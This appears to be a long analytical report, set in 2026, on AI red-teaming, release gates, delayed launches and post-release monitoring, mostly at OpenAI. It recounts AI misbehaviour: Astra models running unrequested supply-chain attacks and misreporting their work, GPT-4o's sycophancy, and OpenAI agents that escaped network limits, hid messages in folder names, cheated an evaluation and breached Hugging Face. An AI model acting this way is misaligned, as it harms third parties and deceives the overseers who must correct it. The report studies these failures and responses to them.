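Most of these tests measure whether a malicious user can misuse a model. UK AISI also tested whether Astra would carry out attacks nobody had asked for. It focused on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. UK AISI had reason to take this seriously, because agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cybersecurity exercises. AISI says the exercise involved seven models and 122 runs.

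Before Astra's launch, UK AISI placed it in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. The classifiers that would normally block such attacks were off during the tests.

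OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before UK AISI's account, gives a lower figure of 60 runs out of 499, or 12%. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test. The card reports that the figure fell to 2 out of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. This suggests an easy precaution, but customers won't always think to list everything an agent must not do. Astra often asked for permission before acting, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

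OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

The conflict may come partly from what each test counted. Completing a supply-chain attack requires skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried and failed more often. However, UK AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned attack activity overall, so skill doesn't fully explain the difference. The two tests also presented different opportunities and incentives to misbehave, and a model may misbehave in one but not the other. Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it was confident that it was in a simulation, the 29.2% would overstate the danger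 to real systems. UK AISI said it was possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

UK AISI's finding had no documented effect on the product. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with its cybersecurity safeguards and a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions during customers' sessions. The monitor can pause some conversations if it detects serious misbehaviour. It addresses the behaviour UK AISI observed, but OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the launch safeguards. *Path to Astra* had also said that any model with such strong cybersecurity abilities needs protection against its own unauthorised actions. OpenAI would therefore probably have added the monitor without UK AISI's test. Neither the system card nor Help Net Security reports a repeat of the test with the safeguards on, which would have been a better guide to the released product's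 risk.

OpenAI disclosed UK AISI's initial result in the system card. But *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, says the launch announcement left out these independent findings. The announcement instead promoted a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A customer who read only the announcement would have missed the unfavourable result.

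By the time OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, it was treating such behaviour as a reason not to release a model, although its head of safety systems explained the decision in terms of the company's own standard.

UK AISI published another worrying result in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models' safeguards were again turned off, and no human defenders were present. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

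By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been available for about two weeks. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter cybersecurity safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The clearest response came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their risks. Testing what a model can do may not reveal a specific fault for its developer to fix, but people whose systems the model could attack can still learn of the risk from the results.

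### Is red-teaming theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises and more than 100 research papers to ask whether the practice is "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without reducing the danger. Organisers often gave testers a vague purpose, such as finding harmful behaviour, and disclosed little about who had tested what. There was no standard for reporting results, and nothing obliged developers to fix the problems testers found or say whether they had. Feffer and colleagues still think red-teaming is useful, but they object to companies and governments treating it as an answer to every worry about AI. They offer questions for organisers to answer before and after each exercise.

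OpenAI and Anthropic say that outside testing has led to improvements and that long collaborations find more problems than a single test before launch does. OpenAI omits details that attackers could use from its public account of Astra's safeguards.

The complaint about vague aims mostly doesn't apply to these cases. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks of biological safeguards, and the four organisations that attacked Astra had written criteria for a serious jailbreak. But a precise target can make a result look cleaner than it is, because "no qualifying jailbreak" doesn't rule out weaker jailbreaks or kinds of harm that the test didn't cover.

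The companies have done less to answer the complaint about unreported fixes. They have a good reason to keep an attack secret while it still works, but they don't need to hide the totals. A developer could announce, for example, that outsiders had reported 14 serious faults, that it had fixed 11 before launch, and that retests had confirmed nine of the repairs. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this. The 2025 accounts instead give examples of repairs that the companies selected themselves.

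Developers still have no duty to act on what red teams find. CAISI and UK AISI did the 2025 work under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI could choose whether to repair ChatGPT Agent. The fault was specific and its engineers could fix it quickly, and OpenAI did so within a day. Changing Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions would probably have required more training and a later launch. OpenAI published that finding and released the model.

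## Who can stop or delay a release

A warning changes a release only if it reaches someone with the power to delay or stop it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, very few people have that power, and the companies' written rules leave them a lot of discretion.

### OpenAI's release gate

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own improvement. If tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold in one of these areas, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a launch, but chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

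The thresholds also need interpreting. OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether a target is "well-protected".

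When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against this definition, the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

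OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold if its leaders, who also want to sell the model, judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It may also relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

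Staff have more power to stop a model's activity inside the company. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, a suspected breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot. The alarm came after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If that alarm had the highest priority, the teams took much longer than the 30 minutes set in the rules.

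### Anthropic's conditional pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called the change striking. The new policy commits Anthropic to a delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. With a two-month lead, Anthropic would be committed to a delay of at most two months.

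Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but it makes the pledge hard to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and a company that wants to continue can usually find a rival that seems close behind.

Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. They had to show their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, before going ahead. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. A company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other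 shareholder matters.

Investors who dislike a delay can't outvote the founders, and the founders can't elect most of the board. But replacing directors is a slow way to influence a launch that may be days away.

### Two launches of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the Post that the tests took a single week, which was enough to finish them, but that the schedule was squeezed and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff.

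The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days. It also reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's system card, published in August 2024, rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other categories. The framework at the time allowed the release of any model rated medium or below.

The claims about pressure rest on testimony, and outside red teamers had already been testing versions of GPT-4o for months. Still, once a company has set a release date and invited guests, acting on a bad test result becomes more expensive and embarrassing.

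A year later, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, safe or popular. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, although each change had looked helpful when tested alone.

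The weight given to user ratings in training can change how a model behaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

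OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem during its review. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Experienced employees talked with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people still using the old version.

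The automated tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. However, some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it chose to launch. In its later account, OpenAI called this the wrong decision but didn't name the person who made it.

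The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on users' approval, which had also contributed to the problem in training. A more flattering model could get better ratings in the test as its behaviour got worse. In a blog post about OpenAI's own account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the testers.

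OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch review. Somebody must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and deception, unreliability, false statements or personality problems can block it. The company committed to acting on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B results look good. It also started adding sycophancy tests to the review and planned an extra trial phase, in some cases, for volunteers to give direct feedback. It promised to announce even small updates, along with their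 known limitations.

These changes address the reasons the warning failed, but testers' impressions are hard to turn into a rule for blocking releases. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five, blocking every one would have stopped several acceptable updates along with the bad one. OpenAI would need to record testers' unease before each launch and compare it with what happened afterwards to know how much weight to give it.

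### Releases that developers held back

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its downloadable (open-weight) model, which it had planned to release the following week. Altman said the team needed more time to test high-risk areas and gave no new date. OpenAI released the model in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, head of research for the project, pointing out that OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model after release. By contrast, OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within a day.

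OpenAI's next well-documented delay involved GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It began taking these steps more than three weeks before it confirmed a Critical rating.

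Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay of Astra might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already kept its finished Mythos model from the general public that spring over similar abilities, but OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development.

OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first warning. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The written threshold changed the terms of Astra's release and probably its date, but OpenAI still sold the model.

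On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns raised by its researchers, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't identify.

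OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat faults like these as reasons to block a launch, so the new review may have had some effect on the decision. But the faults were also much more dangerous in a model that could attack computer systems, and OpenAI might have stopped the launch under its old rules.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers got a new Astra model about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. By then, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. The report doesn't give GPT-6.2's scores on the two evaluations that its predecessor did badly on, so it can't show whether the extra weeks fixed those faults.

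Meta has disclosed less about its delay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was also suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and blamed a misconfiguration, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This may be why Meta delayed the launch, but it hasn't published the warning behind the delay, the original date or who made the decision.

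Anthropic's delay came earlier, before the model existed. The company moved the first stage of training from November 2026 to January 2027 to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard than it could then meet. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

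Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company also began moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, out of the teams that build its models. This makes the delay more credible, because a six-week pause would do little for safety if nobody used the time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei has also described paused launches as "costly delays". Anthropic continued, however, to update its existing Mythos and Fable models during the autumn.

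### Why developers heeded some warnings and not others

The table compares the seven cases. "Not disclosed" means that the company hasn't identified the people involved.

| Case | Warning | Who raised it | Who decided | Commercial pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time for safety tests | Safety staff, as later reported | OpenAI's leadership | Google's conference the next day | Released on schedule |
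| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour felt slightly off | Some expert testers | Not disclosed | Trial users liked it | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | High-risk areas needed more tests | OpenAI's team | Announced by Altman | Launch due the next week | Delayed until August |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Staff running internal evaluations | OpenAI's leadership | Rivalry with Anthropic | Delayed, then released with restrictions |
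| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its scope and misreported its work | OpenAI's researchers | Not disclosed; explained by Jain | Planned October launch | Cancelled; successor released in November |
| Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Not disclosed | Announced by Zuckerberg | Rivalry with other developers | Delayed |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment below a new standard | Not disclosed | Announced by Amodei | Stock market debut 11 days before the announcement | Training delayed by at least six weeks |

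Budgets explain little of the difference. In May 2024 the safety team was short of time. In April 2025 OpenAI already employed the testers who noticed that something was off, but it had no test for sycophancy and no rule giving weight to the testers' opinion, neither of which would have cost much. Money may have mattered indirectly in 2026, because somebody had to build the evaluations that exposed GPT-6.1's faults.

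Formal authority at OpenAI also changed too little to explain why the company launched in two of these cases and held back in three. The chief executive could have stopped any of the five releases. The new launch review gave behavioural problems more weight after April 2025, but it didn't give testers a veto.

Written thresholds mattered most with Astra, because OpenAI had decided in advance which capabilities would make a model Critical and what safeguards it would need. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o against thresholds in 2024, but reportedly rushed the tests. The thresholds didn't cover the sycophantic update because they concern catastrophic harm. Nine months after weakening its written pledge, Anthropic delayed its training by applying a standard it had only recently adopted. A written threshold can help people win an argument for delay, but companies have also delayed without one, and having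 one doesn't always prevent rushing.

Recent incidents fit the pattern better. All four delays or cancellations from August 2026 onwards came after OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and by late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their models too. The two warnings that failed to stop a launch came before that summer, but so did the delay to the open-weight model and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public. After the Hugging Face breach, UK AISI found that Astra had attempted unrequested attacks, but this didn't stop Astra's release.

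Seven cases are also too few to rule out chance. Five of them ended in a delay or cancellation, so four cases picked at random would have a one in seven chance of all being among those five. Models had also become more dangerous by the summer of 2026, which could have caused both the incidents and the greater caution. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but the company was under other public pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut.

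It may also matter whether a warning is backed by measurements. Astra's warning came with test results, and OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 with the model it was meant to replace. The testers in April 2025 had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. An executive who stops a launch has to justify it to colleagues, customers and investors, which is much easier with a measurement. Dangers that nobody can yet measure are therefore less likely to stop a release, even if the people who notice them are right.

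The public record also omits releases that companies cancelled without announcing it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company has never publicly named it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have said some of their newest models may never reach the public. A developer can also drop a model because it is too expensive or not good enough, and outsiders could not tell these cases from cancellations for safety.

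Selective announcements could make developers seem to be growing more cautious when they aren't. Suppose a company cancels four releases a year for safety reasons, and announces one of them in 2025 and three in 2026. Its visible cancellations would triple although its behaviour hadn't changed. Companies had more reason to advertise caution after the summer's incidents, which may explain some of the apparent change in 2026. An embedded assessor could correct for this by keeping a confidential list of planned releases, with the original date, any safety objection and the final decision for each, and publishing the yearly totals.

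### Rivals and the cost of delay

The usual argument against waiting is that a rival will take the customers and release something just as dangerous. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. A delay also loses more progress when models are improving faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

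Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a delay could cost. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day (The Indian Express, 2026). If we assume that waiting six weeks for a new model would cost it 10% of its sales over that period, it would lose about $380 million, more than half its operating loss for the half-year. Anthropic tells investors that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position.

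Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. But one day's price is weak evidence, because he announced other plans in the same essay and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month to the training of an advanced model, so if this was the same delay, investors had known about it for weeks.

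Developers sometimes slow down before their rivals do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced its training pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too, Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both pauses were brief, so they show that companies will accept a delay of a few weeks, but not whether they would accept a delay of a year.

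Developers also partly create the rivalry themselves. Amodei argues that a successful, careful company can push others to copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI also pushes others to go faster, and considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Each developer can then cite its rivals' speed as a reason not to wait, even if its own releases helped cause that speed.

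A law that applied to every developer would reduce this problem. Amodei wants one that blocks the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives some idea of how much more delay the company thinks it could accept if its rivals had to wait too.

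### What early release can teach

Some developers also object to long delays because tests can't reproduce everything that people do with a product. They think it is safest to release a model early to a limited group, watch what happens, and then widen access. OpenAI made part of this argument after the GPT-4o update, writing that real-world use helps it find subtle problems and learn what matters to users. The update partly supports the argument, because within about two days of full release OpenAI noticed a problem that weeks of development and review had missed.

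But the small trial before the launch had missed the sycophancy too. The problem was common enough for a small group to encounter, so a larger trial with the same measurements might have been just as misleading. OpenAI needed to test for different things, such as whether the model agreed with users when they were wrong. A limited release reveals a fault only if someone measures it or listens to users who describe it. The volunteer phase OpenAI planned afterwards could help, because people can report problems nobody thought to measure.

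The first users also bear the risk while the developer learns how the model behaves. This is easier to defend when the flaw is a clumsy writing style than when the model encourages someone in distress to act on impulse. Security professionals who agree to test Astra's cyber abilities know what they are testing, whereas most people who received the GPT-4o update did not know the model had changed.

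A limited release must also last long enough to be informative. When OpenAI gave selected organisations access to Astra, it promised paying ChatGPT users access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to discover that a filter blocks too many harmless requests, but not to detect harms that build up over weeks, such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot.

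## Monitoring and repair after release

Some faults appear only when customers use a product, so a company needs staff who can find and repair them after launch. Suppose an airline updates its chatbot, and the new version starts promising refunds that the airline doesn't give. To work out which update caused the fault and which customers it affected, the airline needs logs that record each conversation and the chatbot version that produced it.

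A detector, often a second AI model, scans the logs and flags suspicious conversations. A reviewer checks whether the promises in them break the airline's policy. If they do, engineers can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or block refund questions until they find the cause. Somebody has to write to the customers who received a false promise. The team should also add refund questions to the tests for the next update, or the fault may return.

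A shortage of people at one step can waste the work done at the others. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 conversations a day and ten reviewers can check 100 each. If three of them leave, the backlog grows by 300 a day. After 20 days, 6,000 conversations are waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait more than eight days for a reviewer. Making the detector less sensitive would shorten the queue but let more faults through. If there are too few engineers, customers will keep running into faults that reviewers have already confirmed. And if nobody has time to write to customers, some will book flights they wrongly believe they can cancel.

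### The staff cuts at Twitter

The closest measured case of a cut to this kind of work is Twitter, now X. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022. Most of its employees soon resigned or were laid off, including many in trust and safety, the department that handles abuse.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner used a legal notice to demand figures from X, formerly Twitter. The company had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide and 45% in the Asia-Pacific region, and its trust and safety engineers by 80%, according to ZDNET's *Australia slams Twitter (now X) for 80% cut in trust and safety*. Responses to user reports became 20% slower for hateful tweets and 75% slower for hateful direct messages. Users waited up to 28 hours for a response, according to Information Age's *X shedding safety staff, reinstating banned accounts*.

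X supplied these figures itself. The regulator, eSafety, found that X had not complied with the notice and had tried to correct some omissions only after the deadline (*Key Findings Basic Online Safety Expectations*, 2024). The 20% slowdown is also smaller than the airline example would suggest for a 30% cut. X may have had spare capacity, automated some decisions or spent less time on each report. Response times don't show which of these explanations is right, or whether moderators made the right decisions.

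In *X under Musk’s leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured whether hate speech itself increased. They collected English-language posts containing slurs from random five-minute periods between January 2022 and June 2023, then used an automated toxicity score to discard posts that were probably not hateful. They read 100 of the remaining posts and found 91 clearly harmful. For comparison, they collected ordinary posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell". The table gives their estimated weekly averages.

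| | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with hate speech | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Posts with transphobic slurs | 115 | 418 | about +260% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

Ordinary posts also increased, so relative to normal activity, hate speech rose by about 38%. The paper reports likes less carefully. Likes on hate posts rose by 70%, which the abstract describes as a doubling. The paper gives the increase in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly totals imply 32%. All three figures are smaller than the increase for hate posts.

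The staff cuts cannot explain the whole increase, because hate speech began to rise just before Musk bought the company, and Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim. Their result depends on which words count as hateful. An earlier study found that hate speech had roughly doubled, partly because it counted an insult about people's intelligence that Hickey and colleagues left out.

X also disbanded its Trust and Safety Advisory Council, and many users left for rival networks. Between November 2022 and May 2023 it reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said were based in Australia. X had suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct and gave them no extra scrutiny on their return, according to Women's Agenda's *A perfect storm*. In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, Inman Grant says the staff cuts and reinstatements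 together made the network less safe.

The slower responses are better evidence about the effects of the staff cuts than the rise in hate speech is, because answering reports was part of the department's job. But Inman Grant said only that the cuts "coincided with" the slowdown (B&T, *eSafety Commissioner Slams Twitter/X For Creating “Perfect Storm” For Online Hate*).

Like X, AI companies review flagged content and decide which users to ban. But a chatbot's harmful answers come from the company's own model rather than from its users, and engineers can retrain or roll back that model for everyone at once. An AI company may therefore need fewer people to repair a common fault. Outsiders would find it harder to measure the effect of a staff cut at an AI company, because most conversations with chatbots are private. Hickey and colleagues could count public posts on X until the company cut off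 their access to its data during the study.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

A 28-hour wait would be far too long when an AI agent is attacking computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, an evaluation OpenAI was using to test their hacking skills.

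Monitoring of released products, however well staffed, would have missed the attack because no customer was using these agents. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers, but the version being tested ran with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a store on OpenAI's research network. They learned to use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

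| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, one team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the network | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Took it offline and closed the known routes |
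| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the attack first, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

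On 19 July, an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own network led the company to the answer. The alert came almost eight days after the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. It then found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

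When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agent, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. AI agents did the analysis in hours, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

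The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down the people repairing the damage.

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack had happened mostly over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

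### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes that staff knew about but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Within two days of the repairs, agents running on that model had built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. A model can thus learn habits from a fault during training and keep them after engineers fix the fault.

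The test also encouraged the agents to cheat. It included 198 tasks, 22% of the 898 total, that no model had solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it is now training models to stay within bounds and setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run. These changes can work only if the people who study incidents share what they learn with the people who design tests and training.

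OpenAI has also extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Before the attack, this monitoring focused mainly on employees' use of AI for programming. The new system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, and it pages them at any hour about the most serious alerts. The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. It has also added decoys that raise an alarm when an agent interacts with them.

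OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company made it after studying the attack in detail, so it knew what to look for. A page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but still advised that the test could continue. The people in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages even after the July outage.

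Under a new rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. This addresses that decision more directly than extra detection does. The rule is easy to write, but it will waste time and computing power whenever a false alarm stops a useful experiment.

Outsiders have not examined this part of the story. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June alert, the outage and OpenAI's response on 19 July. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI to explain why its staff failed to act, although the company admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

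### Eighty-four days to report a breach

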